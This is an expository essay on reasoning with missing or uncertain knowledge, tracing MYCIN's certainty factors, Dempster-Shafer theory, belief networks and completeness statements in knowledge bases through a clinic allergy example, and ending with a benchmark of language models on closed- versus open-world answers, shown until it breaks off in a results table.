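NOTSAME and THOUGHTNOT differ only when the answer is unknown, so choosing between them is the same choice as in the example of the school bus at the railway crossing. NOTSAME resembles negation as failure, and THOUGHTNOT resembles strong negation. The wrong choice is especially dangerous here because NOTSAME returns a certainty of 1 whenever it succeeds. A rule that used NOTSAME to rule out an allergy before recommending penicillin would apply to Ben at full strength, even though nobody had asked him about allergies.

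*Uncertainty and Evidential Support* prints in full an argument about the threshold within the project in February 1976. Victor Yu, a physician, was writing meningitis rules with factors of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.15. It takes five rules at 0.05, or three at 0.1, to get above the 0.2 threshold. William Clancey, then a student, objected that he could not see how evidence for a fact could still leave it unknown. A few days later he changed his mind and accepted small factors as long as the rule stood on its own, and he proposed a way to check whether MYCIN's rules did.

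### One zero for two situations

Suppose Ana's former doctor supports the allergy with a factor of 0.6 and the later note counts against it with −0.6. The combined factor is (0.6 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0. Ben's factor is also 0 if nobody has asked him. A zero can also mean that nobody wrote a rule bearing on the question.

The doctor should simply ask Ben, but Ana may need a skin test. MYCIN's 1975 design could have distinguished the two patients because it stored belief and disbelief separately. Ana would have had 0.6 for each, and Ben 0 for each. The revised program stored only the combined factor, which saved computation but lost the distinction. It did keep a record of the rules it applied, so a physician who asked how it had reached a conclusion could still find the conflict. Any single number for belief can lose this distinction, including the confidence that a language model states.

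### The less probable hypothesis can rank higher

Barclay Adams, a researcher at Massachusetts General Hospital, published a critique in 1976. It compares two hypotheses. New evidence raises the probability of one from 0.8 to 0.9 and of the other from 0.2 to 0.8. By the original definition, their certainty factors are:

(0.9 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8) = 0.5

(0.8 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.75

The second hypothesis gets the higher certainty factor although it is still less probable than the first. A certainty factor measures how much the evidence has changed a hypothesis's probability, but MYCIN also used it to rank hypotheses, as if it measured the resulting probability.

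The builders could partly answer this objection, because a certainty factor is close to the updated probability when the prior is small. If evidence raises a probability from 1% to 60%, the certainty factor is 0.596. An unidentified organism could be any of many species, so each species has a small prior. But MYCIN also used certainty factors for yes-or-no questions, where either "yes" or "no" must have a prior of at least 0.5. Even so, this error affected MYCIN less than it would a program that picks a single best diagnosis, because MYCIN recommended treatment for a whole group of leading candidates.

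Adams also showed that experts could not choose the numbers freely, although nothing in the program indicated this. He derived MYCIN's formula for supporting evidence from probability theory by assuming that the pieces of evidence are independent, both among all patients and among those without the disease. For opposing evidence, he assumed independence among all patients and among those with the disease. The assumptions for opposing evidence are enough to restrict the numbers an expert can choose. If a disease has a prior probability of 1/11 and a finding has a measure of belief of 0.7, the finding raises the probability to 8/11. Since no probability can exceed 1, an independent second finding can multiply it by at most 11/8, so the second finding's measure of belief can't be above about 0.04. An expert who gave both findings 0.7 would have contradicted the independence assumption.

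MYCIN's output shows such contradictions. In one of van Melle's examples, the program identifies an organism as *E. coli* (0.74), Bacteroides (0.7) or one of several other possibilities. An organism has only one identity, and under the original definitions the factors of mutually exclusive hypotheses can't add up to more than 1, but these two alone add up to 1.44. In an internal memo of January 1976, Shortliffe noted that the rules often broke this limit and outlined five alternative models. The project adopted none of them, partly for lack of time and largely because the program was performing well.

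### Certainty factors as likelihood ratios

In 1986 David Heckerman gave the combination formula a more consistent meaning. He used the *likelihood ratio*, which states how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false:

λ = P(e | h) / P(e | not h)

By Bayes' theorem, one multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by λ to get its new odds, and independent pieces of evidence simply multiply their ratios. Heckerman showed that the revised formula does exactly this if a certainty factor stands for:

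CF = 1 − 1/λ, if λ is 1 or more

CF = λ − 1, if λ is less than 1

Ana's three reports confirm it:

| Report | Certainty factor | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Childhood rash | 0.4 | 1.67 |
| Former doctor's letter | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| Penicillin without a reaction | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| All three | 0.52 | 2.08 |

Multiplying the first three ratios gives 2.08, which corresponds to a certainty factor of 1 − 1/2.08, or 0.52. The two reports with factors of 0.6 and −0.6 have ratios of 2.5 and 0.4, whose product is 1. On this reading, a factor of 0 means the odds have not changed.

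A certainty factor is also of little use without a prior. A ratio of 2.08 roughly doubles the odds. If 10% of patients are allergic to penicillin, Ana's probability rises only to 19%, and if half of them are, it rises to 68%. Under Shortliffe and Buchanan's original definition, the same factor of 0.52 would raise it to 57% and 76%. So the formula the program used to combine certainty factors did not fit their original definition.

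Multiplying ratios is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent among cases where the hypothesis is true, and also among cases where it is false. With more than two possible hypotheses, this is even harder to satisfy than the independence assumption of idiot Bayes. Heckerman's example is an unidentified aircraft. Speed and size might be independent among planes of any one type. But "not a fighter" covers many types, from small propeller planes to airliners, and among those the faster planes tend to be larger.

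For chains of rules, Heckerman's 1986 analysis also required the network of rules to be a tree, in which no piece of evidence reaches a hypothesis by more than one route. Reports about the Chernobyl disaster illustrate why. Radio, television and a newspaper each report thousands of deaths, but all three rely on the same telephone interview. If each report has a certainty factor of 0.6, MYCIN's formula combines them into 0.94, although they share one source.

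Certainty factors can give the wrong answer even when the rules form a tree. Heckerman describes Mr. Holmes, whose two neighbours phone to say that his burglar alarm is ringing. With factors of 0.5 and 0.9 for the calls, the certainty that the alarm rang is 0.95. A rule from alarm to burglary with a factor of 0.99 then gives burglary a certainty of 0.94. Holmes then hears on the radio that there has been an earthquake, which can also set off the alarm. This makes it more certain that the alarm rang, so the rules raise the certainty of burglary to 0.99. It should have gone down, because the earthquake explains the alarm.

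If the builder added a rule that an earthquake counts against a burglary, news of an earthquake would lower Holmes's belief in a burglary even when nobody had phoned, though it should have no effect then. To get every case right, the builder would need eight rules, one for each combination of the two calls and the news report.

Clancey had run into the same problem in 1976 with rules for deciding whether to carry an umbrella. A forecast of a 20% chance of rain and the presence of many clouds each supported rain with 0.1, and summer counted against it with −0.9. The formula used at the time gave −0.71 for the three together. Clancey would have said 0.5, because clouds and a forecast of rain mean much more in summer than in winter. The revised formula gives −0.88, which is even further off.

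### Did the exact numbers matter?

MYCIN performed well despite all this, and its builders wanted to know how much its advice depended on the numbers. In 1979 Clancey and Greg Cooper took ten patient cases from an earlier evaluation of the meningitis rules and ran them with coarser certainty factors. With five intervals, for example, they rounded every factor to 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, and treated negative factors the same way. They left the combination formula unchanged. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* reports the results:

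| Intervals between 0 and 1 | Cases (out of ten) in which the list of organisms changed | Cases in which the drugs changed as well |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 |

With five intervals, the list of organisms changed in three cases, but the recommended drugs changed in none. With two intervals, which allow only the values 0, 0.5 and 1, seven of the ten patients would still have received the same drugs. The larger effect of the two-interval scale is not surprising. Apart from the factors of rules that are certain, the most common were around 0.8 and 0.2, which this scale rounds to 1 and 0. Much of the weak evidence therefore no longer counted, though half-strength evidence still did.

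The test is good evidence that experts did not have to choose carefully between 0.6 and 0.7 for a rule. MYCIN's chains of reasoning were short and a single rule often settled a conclusion, so small errors had little chance to accumulate. Adams gave much the same explanation for the program's success, and thought the method would do worse in many other fields. The results were also stable partly because one antibiotic often works against several organisms. However, the test used only ten cases. Rounding also left the rules' structure unchanged, so the test could not show whether MYCIN counted related evidence twice, or whether it mattered that a zero had two meanings.

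Many builders adopted the method anyway. MYCIN's team removed the medical rules and offered the rest of the program as EMYCIN, a *shell* that other builders could fill with rules for their own subjects. Others used certainty factors in IRIS, a program for diagnosing glaucoma. Purdue University's *Certainty Factors* says most numerical certainty factors in expert systems are based on MYCIN's, and Heckerman, despite his criticism, calls the model the standard approach to uncertainty in rule-based systems. An expert had to supply only one number per rule, and some of MYCIN's builders preferred that to a sounder theory that required two or more.

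### An interval instead of a number

*Dempster-Shafer theory* offers a way to distinguish ignorance from conflicting evidence. Arthur Dempster developed the basic ideas in the 1960s, and Glenn Shafer extended them in a 1976 book. Gordon and Shortliffe (1984), in *The Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*, examine how the theory could apply to MYCIN, although the project never built it into the program.

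The theory starts from a complete list of mutually exclusive possibilities. Evidence distributes a total weight of 1 over *sets* of these possibilities, and the weight within a set need not be divided. For example, Gordon and Shortliffe consider four causes of a patient's jaundice: hepatitis, cirrhosis, gallstones and pancreatic cancer. A finding may indicate a problem inside the liver, meaning hepatitis or cirrhosis, without favouring either. If the finding has a strength of 0.6, the set {hepatitis, cirrhosis} gets a weight of 0.6. The other 0.4 stays with the set of all four causes, and none of it counts against the liver diseases. MYCIN's expert had asked for this in the case of streptococcus.

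Two sums then describe how far the evidence supports a set A:

belief(A) = the total weight of all sets that lie entirely within A

plausibility(A) = the total weight of all sets that share at least one possibility with A

The true probability may lie anywhere between the two bounds. The interval is 0.6 to 1 for "hepatitis or cirrhosis", 0 to 0.4 for gallstones, and 0 to 1 for hepatitis alone.

This scheme represents Dev's entry well. All the weight goes to the set of combinations that include penicillin or ibuprofen, so "allergic to at least one of the two" has an interval from 1 to 1, and "allergic to penicillin" has one from 0 to 1. When all the weight is on one set of possible worlds, as it is here, a statement has a belief of 1 exactly when it is a certain answer.

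To combine two independent pieces of evidence, *Dempster's rule* multiplies each weight from one by each weight from the other and assigns the product to the possibilities that both sets have in common. It discards any product whose sets have nothing in common, and scales up the rest to add up to 1. Here is how it works for Ana, with one report that supports the allergy at 0.6 and another that opposes it at 0.6:

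- allergic, from the first report, and undecided, from the second: 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24
- undecided and not allergic: 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24
- undecided and undecided: 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16
- allergic and not allergic: 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, which the rule discards

Dividing the remaining weights by 0.64 gives 0.375 for "allergic", 0.375 for "not allergic" and 0.25 for "undecided". The three patients below would all have a certainty factor of 0, but their intervals differ:

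| Patient | Belief in a penicillin allergy | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Ben, if nobody asked | 0 | 1 |
| Ana, with equally strong reports for and against | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| A patient from a group in which exactly half are known to be allergic | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Dempster's rule also reproduces some of MYCIN's arithmetic. Two supporting reports with strengths of 0.4 and 0.6 give a belief of 0.76, the same value as MYCIN's combined certainty factor. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* notes that Bayesian statistics and several aspects of the certainty-factor model are special cases of Dempster-Shafer theory.

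The method can require a lot of computation, since 100 possible organisms form about 10³⁰ sets that could receive weight. Lotfi Zadeh, the inventor of fuzzy logic, pointed out that discarding conflicts can also lead to strange results. Suppose one doctor puts 0.99 on penicillin as the only cause of a reaction and 0.01 on latex, and another puts 0.99 on ibuprofen and 0.01 on latex. Latex is the only cause that both consider possible, so the rule gives it a weight of 1. The rule also assumes that pieces of evidence are independent, so it counts the Chernobyl interview three times, as MYCIN would.

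### Belief networks

*Belief networks* stay within ordinary probability and handle related evidence by representing the relationships. Each node is a question, such as "Is Dev allergic to penicillin?", and arrows usually run from causes to effects. For each node, the builder supplies the probability of each answer given every combination of its direct causes. Software then uses Bayes' theorem to calculate the other probabilities. Heckerman traces the idea to several people who developed it independently, beginning with Sewall Wright in 1921.

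Pointing the arrows from disease to symptom also helps the experts. MYCIN's rules had to run from observations to diagnoses, but physicians find it easier to estimate how often a disease produces a symptom than how often a symptom indicates the disease. The first figure is also more stable. How often a rash indicates a penicillin allergy, for example, depends on how many other things cause rashes in the local population.

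Dev's case shows how a network handles competing causes. Suppose 10% of patients are allergic to penicillin and, independently, 10% are allergic to ibuprofen. Suppose also that patients who take both drugs react if and only if they are allergic to at least one. Out of 1,000 patients, 190 would react, and 100 of those are allergic to penicillin, so once Dev has reacted, his probability of a penicillin allergy is 100/190, or 53%. If a test then shows that he is allergic to ibuprofen, the probability falls back to 10%, because the ibuprofen allergy fully explains the reaction. If he had never taken the drugs, the same test result would have left the probability at 10%. MYCIN's formulas could produce these results only with a separate rule for each combination of findings. Under Minker's rule, the positive ibuprofen test would have led to the conclusion that Dev is not allergic to penicillin,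 whereas the network returns him to the same risk as everyone else.

A network gives Ben a single probability, so unlike an interval, it does not separate ignorance from even odds. But it can include a node for how the clinic keeps its records. Suppose the nurses ask 70% of patients about penicillin, whether or not they are allergic, and write down every allergy they hear about. Of 1,000 patients, 100 are allergic, and 30 of them have a blank because nobody asked. The 900 patients who are not allergic also have a blank. Given a blank, the probability of an allergy is 30/930, or about 3%.

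The figure is 0 if the nurses ask everyone, as under the closed-world assumption, and 10% if they ask nobody, because the blank then carries no information. But somebody has to estimate how often the nurses ask, and the 3% is an average over patients they asked and patients they did not.

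## Saying where the knowledge is complete

A clinic can often tell which patients its nurses asked about allergies. Suppose it made the question compulsory in January 2020. It can then issue a *completeness statement*, a declaration that its allergy list is complete for patients admitted since that date. This lets the software treat a blank as "no" for those patients and as "unknown" for everyone else.

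### Why web knowledge bases leave the question open

Statements about completeness became more necessary with large public knowledge bases such as Wikidata, which volunteers edit. These knowledge bases store each fact as a subject, a relation and a value, for example (Marie Curie, place of birth, Warsaw). Wikidata grew from 20 million statements in 2015 to 1.2 billion in 2023, according to *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023). Under the closed-world assumption, much of what contributors added in that period would have counted as false in the 2015 version.

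Some facts are missing from a knowledge base because its sources lack them or exist only on paper. Others are missing because the programs that extract facts from text overlook them. The best of these programs found only 75% of the facts in a standard test. Most web knowledge bases therefore adopt the open-world assumption and treat missing facts as unknown.

The drawback is that a knowledge base with only positive facts can then never answer "no". If a user asks for Nobel Peace Prize winners who are not US citizens, the correct result is an empty list, because any winner might have a US citizenship that nobody entered.

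Collins, Warnock and colleagues (1975), in *Reasoning from Incomplete Knowledge*, had already proposed marking in memory which sets are closed, meaning that all their members are known. They worked on SCHOLAR, a program that taught geography by conversation. If a catalogue of moon rocks contains no basalt, "no" is a sensible answer to whether astronauts brought any back. If a geography program has no volcanoes stored for the United States, it should answer "I don't know" when asked whether the country has any. But even in geography some sets are closed. Most American adults can say that Moldavia is not a US state, because they would recognise the name of every state, yet they can't rule out a small American town called Moldavia. Collins and colleagues chose to mark the closed sets because they are rarer than the open ones. They added that whether a set is closed depends on the person as well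 as the subject.

### Declaring part of the records complete

Database researchers later formalised this idea several times. *Approximate Query Answering in Locally Closed Databases* lists versions by Motro (1989), Levy (1996) and Etzioni, Golden and Weld (1997), among others. In all of them, the system treats a missing fact as false only in the parts of the records that somebody has declared complete, which is called a *local closed-world assumption*. Denecker, Cortés-Calabuig and colleagues, in *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of a Theory for Locally Closed Databases*, describe these databases as sound but incomplete, meaning that everything in them is true but some true facts are missing.

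Razniewski and colleagues define completeness by comparing the actual knowledge base K with an imaginary ideal one, K*, that contains every true fact about its subject. If σ selects certain facts, such as the allergies of patients admitted since 2020, then

K is complete for σ if σ(K) = σ(K*)

Suppose Ben was admitted in 2021 and has no entry. If he were allergic to penicillin, the ideal list would contain that allergy. The clinic's statement would cover it, so the actual list would contain it too. It doesn't, so the answer is "no". If he was admitted in 2015, the statement doesn't apply to him and the answer is "unknown". The answer is also "unknown" if the clinic has lost his admission date, because the software can't establish that the statement covers him.

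A single statement that records are complete can replace many negative facts. Suppose 400 of the clinic's 1,000 patients were admitted since 2020, and they have 240 recorded allergies between them. With 500 drugs, these patients form 200,000 patient-drug pairs, so stating that their allergy records are complete implies that there is no allergy in the other 199,760.

It doesn't resolve every uncertainty, though. Here is its effect on the four patients if all were admitted since 2020 and the clinic tracks only penicillin, ibuprofen and latex:

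| Patient | Combinations open without the statement | Combinations open with it | Allergic to penicillin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 1 | yes |
| Ben | 8 | 1 | no |
| Cara | 7 | 3 | unknown |
| Dev | 6 | 3 | unknown |

The statement rules out allergies that no entry refers to. It can't fill in the substance missing from Cara's entry or determine which drug caused Dev's reaction.

When nobody has declared which parts of a knowledge base are complete, a program can fall back on a general rule. Under the *partial completeness assumption*, a knowledge base that has at least one value for a subject and relation has all of them. If it lists one award for Marie Curie, the program concludes that she won no others, but if it lists no pets, the program leaves open whether she had any. Collins and colleagues had noticed people reasoning this way. One person, asked whether Portuguese was the language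 of Mexico, said no, Spanish was. Another said that Philadelphia was in Pennsylvania and so not in New Jersey, apparently without considering that more than one state might have a Philadelphia, as Mississippi also does.

Razniewski and colleagues report that the rule improved the accuracy of automatically generated negative statements by 27% in one evaluation. It is a poor rule for the clinic, because Ana's penicillin entry would imply that she can tolerate latex, and Ben's allergies would remain unknown even if a nurse had asked him about them.

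A *cardinality assertion* gives the number of facts there should be, without listing them. If one records that Marie Curie received 37 awards and the knowledge base lists two, the software can warn users that the list is only about 5% complete. If the count matches the number of entries, the list is complete, and she did not win any award that is not on it.

### Deriving whether an answer is complete

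Users rarely ask exactly the question that a completeness statement covers, so the software has to work out what the statements imply for each query. *Enabling Fine-grained RDF Data Completeness Assessment* (2016) builds on earlier work by Darari, Nutt, Pirrò and Razniewski. It compares the available data G with possible fuller versions G′, each of which contains everything in G and perhaps more. A completeness statement excludes any G′ that adds a fact within the statement's scope. The answer to a query Q is complete if

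Q(G) = Q(G′) for every G′ that the statements allow

A program can't check every fuller version of a database because there are too many, but for simple queries it can reason about a single invented case. One such query is "Which patients admitted in 2021 are allergic to penicillin?"

1. Invent a patient, p, who belongs in the answer. In reality, then, p was admitted in 2021 and p is allergic to penicillin.
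2. Apply the clinic's statement. Because p was admitted after January 2020, the allergy must be on the list.
3. Check whether the available data must contain everything the query needs. The allergy is there, but p's admission date might not be.

So the answer may be incomplete, even though the clinic's statement seems to cover it. The clinic must also state that its admission records for 2021 are complete. With both statements, the data must contain both facts about p, so the query would return p. Since p could be any patient, no name can be missing.

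Sometimes the conclusion also depends on what the data contain. *Enabling Fine-grained RDF Data Completeness Assessment* gives the example of a query for a crew and their children. In the clinic, suppose the list of patients in room 4 is complete, and so are the lists of Ana's and Ben's allergies. If the patient list contains only Ana and Ben, the software can guarantee a complete answer to "What allergies do the patients in room 4 have?" If Cara moves in, the software can no longer guarantee this unless her allergy list is also known to be complete.

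Under Levy's 1999 patent, *System and method for obtaining complete and correct answers*, an answer is complete if no further insertion into the database could change it. In the clinic, the only insertions still possible are outside the declared scope, such as a forgotten allergy of a patient from 2015. If Ben was admitted in 2021, no such insertion can change the answer about him.

A gap in the data does more harm in a query with "not". If a patient is missing from the list of people allergic to penicillin, a query for allergic patients leaves that patient out, but a query for patients who are *not* allergic wrongly includes them. The software therefore needs completeness statements to establish that the second answer is correct. Reasoning about completeness can also be slow, and Razniewski and colleagues note that it is at least as complex as answering the query.

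Completeness statements are also useful to programs that act. Golden, Etzioni and Weld, in *Omnipotence Without Omniscience* (1994), built a planner called XII for a "softbot", a program that carries out tasks on a Unix computer. Suppose it must print every PostScript file in a directory. Under the open-world assumption there could always be another file, so the program could never establish that it had finished or that looking again would be a waste of time. XII solved both problems by storing local closed-world information. Once the program has listed the directory, it can record that it has found every file there, print the PostScript ones and avoid listing the directory again. In experiments, this substantially improved the softbot's performance.

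### Asking what the database knows

Completeness statements connect questions about patients with questions about records, and the two are easy to confuse. In the early 1980s Hector Levesque, a computer scientist, proposed a query language that separates them with an operator K, for "known". K p is true if the database implies p. Reiter took up the idea in 1988, using the example of a database containing only "p or q". A user who asks this database whether p is true gets the answer "unknown", but a user who asks whether p is *known* to be true gets the answer "no".

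The position of K matters when a query contains "someone" or "something". Suppose a nurse's note in the clinic's records reads "one of the patients in room 4 is allergic to latex" but doesn't name the patient.

| Question | In symbols | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is someone in room 4 allergic to latex? | ∃x (room4(x) ∧ allergic(x, latex)) | yes |
| Is someone in room 4 known to be allergic to latex? | ∃x K(room4(x) ∧ allergic(x, latex)) | no |

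The first answer is reason enough to use latex-free gloves in the room. The second means the staff can't yet put a warning on anyone's wristband. If the system allowed only the first question, the staff would have to find out for themselves that the name was missing.

The operator also makes it possible to write the clinic's completeness statement as a formula:

for every x and y: admitted_since_2020(x) ∧ allergic(x, y) → K allergic(x, y)

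In words, if a recent patient has an allergy, the list implies it. Ben was admitted in 2021, and the list does not imply that he is allergic to penicillin, so he is not allergic to it. Without the condition about 2020, the formula would be the closed-world assumption for the whole allergy list.

Reiter's main interest was in *integrity constraints*, the rules a database must satisfy, such as "every employee has a social security number." Suppose the database contains only the fact that Mary is an employee. On one common definition, it satisfies the rule because the two don't contradict each other; Mary may have a number that nobody entered. On another, the database must imply the rule, but then even an empty database fails. Reiter argued that the rule is about the records and requires a *known* number for every *known* employee. Mary's record violates that version, and the empty database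 satisfies it.

The clinic could use such a constraint to make part of its completeness statement true. The software would not save a new patient's record until it contained either "allergic to penicillin" or "not allergic to penicillin". Requiring an entry like this is practical for one drug but hardly for 500.

### Wikidata's two markers

Wikidata lets editors enter "no value" or "unknown value" in place of a value. "No value" means there is nothing to enter. Angela Merkel's entry has "no value" for children, for example, so the answer to whether any particular person is her child is "no". This works as a completeness statement for one subject and one relation. "Unknown value" means a value exists but the editor can't specify it, as with the date of death of someone who certainly died but whose death nobody dated.

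The two markers correspond to Codd's I-mark and A-mark, so Ben would get "no value" if he has no allergies, and Cara would get "unknown value". Despite its name, "unknown value" would be wrong for Ben if nobody had asked him, because it would state that he has an allergy. He should have no entry at all in that case. With K, the three situations look like this:

- "No value" for Ben: K ¬∃y allergic(Ben, y)
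- "Unknown value" for Cara: K ∃y allergic(Cara, y), although there is no y for which K allergic(Cara, y)
- No entry for Ben: neither K ∃y allergic(Ben, y) nor K ¬∃y allergic(Ben, y)

Editors use "no value" sparingly. Razniewski and colleagues counted about 20,600 such statements, or roughly one for every 58,000 statements in Wikidata.

### "I would have heard of it"

Even without a declaration about patients from 2015, a doctor who has treated Ben for years might reason that she would have heard if he were allergic to penicillin. Collins and colleagues call this a *lack-of-knowledge inference*. It has the same form as the clinic's formula, "if it were true, it would be known", but the doctor has to judge for herself whether that holds.

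Their example comes from a conversation about South America. Someone asked whether oil was found anywhere besides Venezuela. The reply was "not particularly", followed by the claim that only Venezuela was making money from it. Collins and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning behind such a reply as a set of conditions, which also show when the inference is reasonable:

- The person remembers nothing that settles the question. He had no oil stored for any other South American country.
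- The property is unusual enough for "no" to be the default. Most countries, he assumed, do not produce oil.
- The fact would be important if it were true, as oil is for Venezuela.
- The person knows the other cases in enough depth. He remembered facts about the other countries that were less important than Venezuela's oil, so he should also have remembered any oil of theirs.

He was wrong, because other South American countries earned smaller amounts from oil. Under the conditions, he would probably have heard of another producer as large as Venezuela, but he was less likely to have heard of a minor one.

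SCHOLAR used the same method. To decide whether Guyana produced rubber, it first looked for a contradiction. If it found none, it compared how much it had stored about Guyana's farm products with how prominent rubber was in its entries for Peru and Colombia, which do produce it. The more it had stored about Guyana, and the more important rubber was to the known producers, the more confidently it answered "no". Collins and colleagues describe the inference as a kind of inverse of induction. Induction concludes that if several countries have a property, a country one knows less about probably has it too. SCHOLAR's inference applies when one knows as much or more about the country, which then probably lacks the property because one would otherwise have noticed it.

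The inference can also rest on what people usually mention when they describe something. *Complete Knowledge Assumption* gives the example of a resort whose description does not mention a beach. A travel program can conclude that the resort is not on one, because whoever supplied the description would have mentioned it.

Gentner and Collins (1981), in *Studies of inference from lack of knowledge*, tested whether people take these conditions into account. Fourteen students read short stories and rated how likely an event was, from −5 (certainly not) to +5 (certainly). In one story, a niece remembered seeing an oriole and a starling but not a robin, and the students judged how likely it was that she had seen a robin and forgotten it. When the stories did not mention a failure to remember, the average rating was 1.26. It fell to −0.10 if the person who couldn't remember was a novice in the subject,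 and to −1.46 if she was an expert. The drop was also larger for memorable things, such as a robin, than for less memorable ones, such as a wren.

Gentner and Collins expected people to judge someone who recalled more similar things as more expert, so that her not remembering something would be stronger evidence against it. In a second experiment, another 14 students treated it as weaker evidence when she remembered five similar things (an average rating of 1.18) than when she remembered two (0.34). Gentner and Collins suspected that the longer list mainly made the students think of more things she might have seen. Both experiments measured how people draw the inference, not how often it is correct. But the students' caution about long lists is sensible for databases too, because a list of 600 allergies may look thorough, but its length is not evidence that anyone asked Ben.

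### Rules that nobody wrote

A system can also have gaps in its rules, and a program can find some of them without testing the system on any patients. *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, by Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, describes such a program for ONCOCIN, an expert system that advised physicians at Stanford's cancer clinic on patients in experimental treatment programmes. For each decision, such as the dose of a drug, the program collects all the conditions that the existing rules mention, builds a table of every combination of their values, and looks for combinations that no rule covers.

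In one example, the decision is how far to reduce the dose of cytoxan, a cancer drug. The rules use three conditions: whether the patient's blood counts warrant a lower dose, whether this is the first cycle of chemotherapy, and whether it is the first cycle after significant radiation. Each condition has two possible values in the table, making eight combinations. The checker found no rule for two of them, including the one for a patient in the first cycle whose blood counts warranted a reduction and who had no recent radiation. It wrote out the conditions of that missing rule and left the dose blank for an expert to supply.

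An expert also has to decide which gaps are real, because some combinations, such as a pregnant man or an alcoholic infant, never occur. While the builders were developing ONCOCIN, the checker found missing rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked. Discussing one meaningless combination also showed the builders that several yes-or-no conditions were really different values of a single condition. *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness* (Nguyen, Perkins and colleagues, 1987) describes a later program, CHECK, that looked for gaps in a wide variety of expert systems.

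Such a checker can combine only the conditions that already appear in some rule. If radiation had not appeared in any rule about cytoxan, the table would have had four rows instead of eight and might have looked complete.

MYCIN's advice on cholera, which dealt with the bacteria but not the diarrhoea, failed in this way. No table built from the program's rules would have revealed the omission, because the rules could not refer to illness. MYCIN's results couldn't have revealed it either, since the program never compared one patient with another.

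Even so, McCarthy reported that within its intended use MYCIN scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and about as well as specialists. A physician would presumably know that the diarrhoea needed treatment and look elsewhere for how to treat it. The physician in effect supplied a completeness statement that the program lacked, namely that its advice covers only antibiotics. The builders could put that statement in the manual, but the program could not use it to warn a physician who hadn't read it.

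### Who certifies, and at what cost

The main objection to completeness statements is that somebody has to verify them, because the database can't. Suppose a patient arrived unconscious in 2022 and nobody went back to ask about allergies. The clinic's statement is then false, and the software answers "no" to all 500 questions about that patient's drugs instead of the "unknown" it would have given without the statement.

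For some relations, nobody could certify completeness even with unlimited time. Razniewski and colleagues point out that Albert Einstein played the violin, but it is unclear how many other hobbies he had, or whether going for a walk or eating chocolate would count. Before declaring anything complete, the clinic would have to settle similar questions, such as whether a rash that a parent remembers from childhood belongs on the list.

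A true statement of completeness can also become false when the world changes. For example, a patient admitted in 2021 may develop an allergy in 2024. Darari and colleagues therefore proposed adding a date up to which a statement is valid, but the date doesn't settle what to conclude afterwards. If a list of Einstein's publications was complete in 2018, it is probably still complete, whereas a list of books *about* Einstein probably isn't. Claims of incompleteness can also become false. Razniewski and colleagues decline to name an incomplete entry in a real knowledge base because readers filled in every one they had named in earlier papers.

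A record is easiest to certify as complete while someone is entering it. For new knowledge bases, Razniewski and colleagues recommend adding checkboxes that authors can tick when they have finished a topic. *Query-driven Data Completeness Management* (2014) shows how to publish completeness statements in the description of a web data source, so that other people's software can use them.

Programs can try to predict the completeness of existing data from indirect signs, such as whether a person is famous or whether the number of values has stopped changing. Razniewski and colleagues describe a system that combined several signs and learned from examples that people had checked. It scored between 90% and 100% on nine of the ten relations tested, on a measure that penalises both false alarms and missed cases. It scored lower on marriage, because it is hard to predict whether someone has had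 another spouse. They recommend statistical methods only after all other options have failed, because such methods are the least reliable.

Prediction may be good enough to direct volunteers to the gaps in Wikidata. But even 95% accuracy would be a poor basis for a clinic to treat a blank allergy field as a "no" before giving penicillin, when a nurse can ask the patient in a few seconds. It makes sense for the clinic to make sure of the answers for a few common and dangerous allergies and leave the rest open. Even then, a compulsory checkbox doesn't prove that anyone asked, because a nurse in a hurry can tick it without asking.

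## Can a language model tell a justified no from an unknown?

A completeness statement is useful only if whoever reads the records applies it, and that reader may now be a language model. The clinic states that its allergy list is complete for patients admitted since January 2020. A model given the list and this statement should read Ben's blank entry as "no" if he was admitted in that period and as "unknown" if he was admitted earlier.

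A model can make two opposite errors here. *Over-closure* means answering "no" when the records leave the matter unknown, and *under-closure* means answering "unknown" when complete records justify a "no". Over-closure is usually the more dangerous error in medicine. *Unknown is not normal* (2026), a study of clinical risk scores, reports that treating undocumented findings as normal gave about one patient in twelve too low a level of urgency. A model could avoid over-closure entirely by always answering "unknown", but staff would then have to question every patient again. A useful test must therefore measure both errors.

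### When the prompt declares what is complete

*ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) tested six models on 320 short scenarios from eight domains, such as hospital access and procurement. Each scenario has facts, if-then rules and a statement that the model must label true, false or unknown. Each appears three times, with the same facts and rules but a different instruction about missing facts, for a total of 960 questions.

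In one scenario, the only fact is that software called Service F passed its unit tests. The only rule is that a service may deploy to production if it passed its unit tests and has deployment approval. The prompt contains no information on whether Service F has approval. The question is whether Service F may deploy.

| Instruction | Relations the prompt declares complete | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
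| Open world | none | unknown |
| Closed world | all five in the scenario's vocabulary | false |
| Local closed world | "has deployment approval" and "may deploy" | false |

The typical mistake is to answer "unknown" in the last case, which the declaration about "may deploy" decides. If the prompt declared only the approvals complete, the model could conclude that Service F has no approval, but it would have to leave open whether Service F may deploy, because the rule gives one way to get permission and there might be others.

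The correct answer changes with the instruction in 192 of the 320 scenarios. In the other 128, it stays the same because the facts and rules prove the statement or the prompt explicitly denies it. Ordinary accuracy is therefore misleading. A program that ignored the instruction and always treated missing facts as false would still score 70%, by correctly answering all 384 questions about those 128 scenarios and half of the 576 questions about the rest. Belardinelli and colleagues therefore also score whole scenarios, giving credit only if the model gets all three versions right. The program would score zero on the 192 scenarios whose answer changes.

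| Model | All 960 questions | 192 changing scenarios, all versions right | Local rule, "false" is correct | Local rule, "unknown" is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.86% | 99.31% | 99.65% | 100% |
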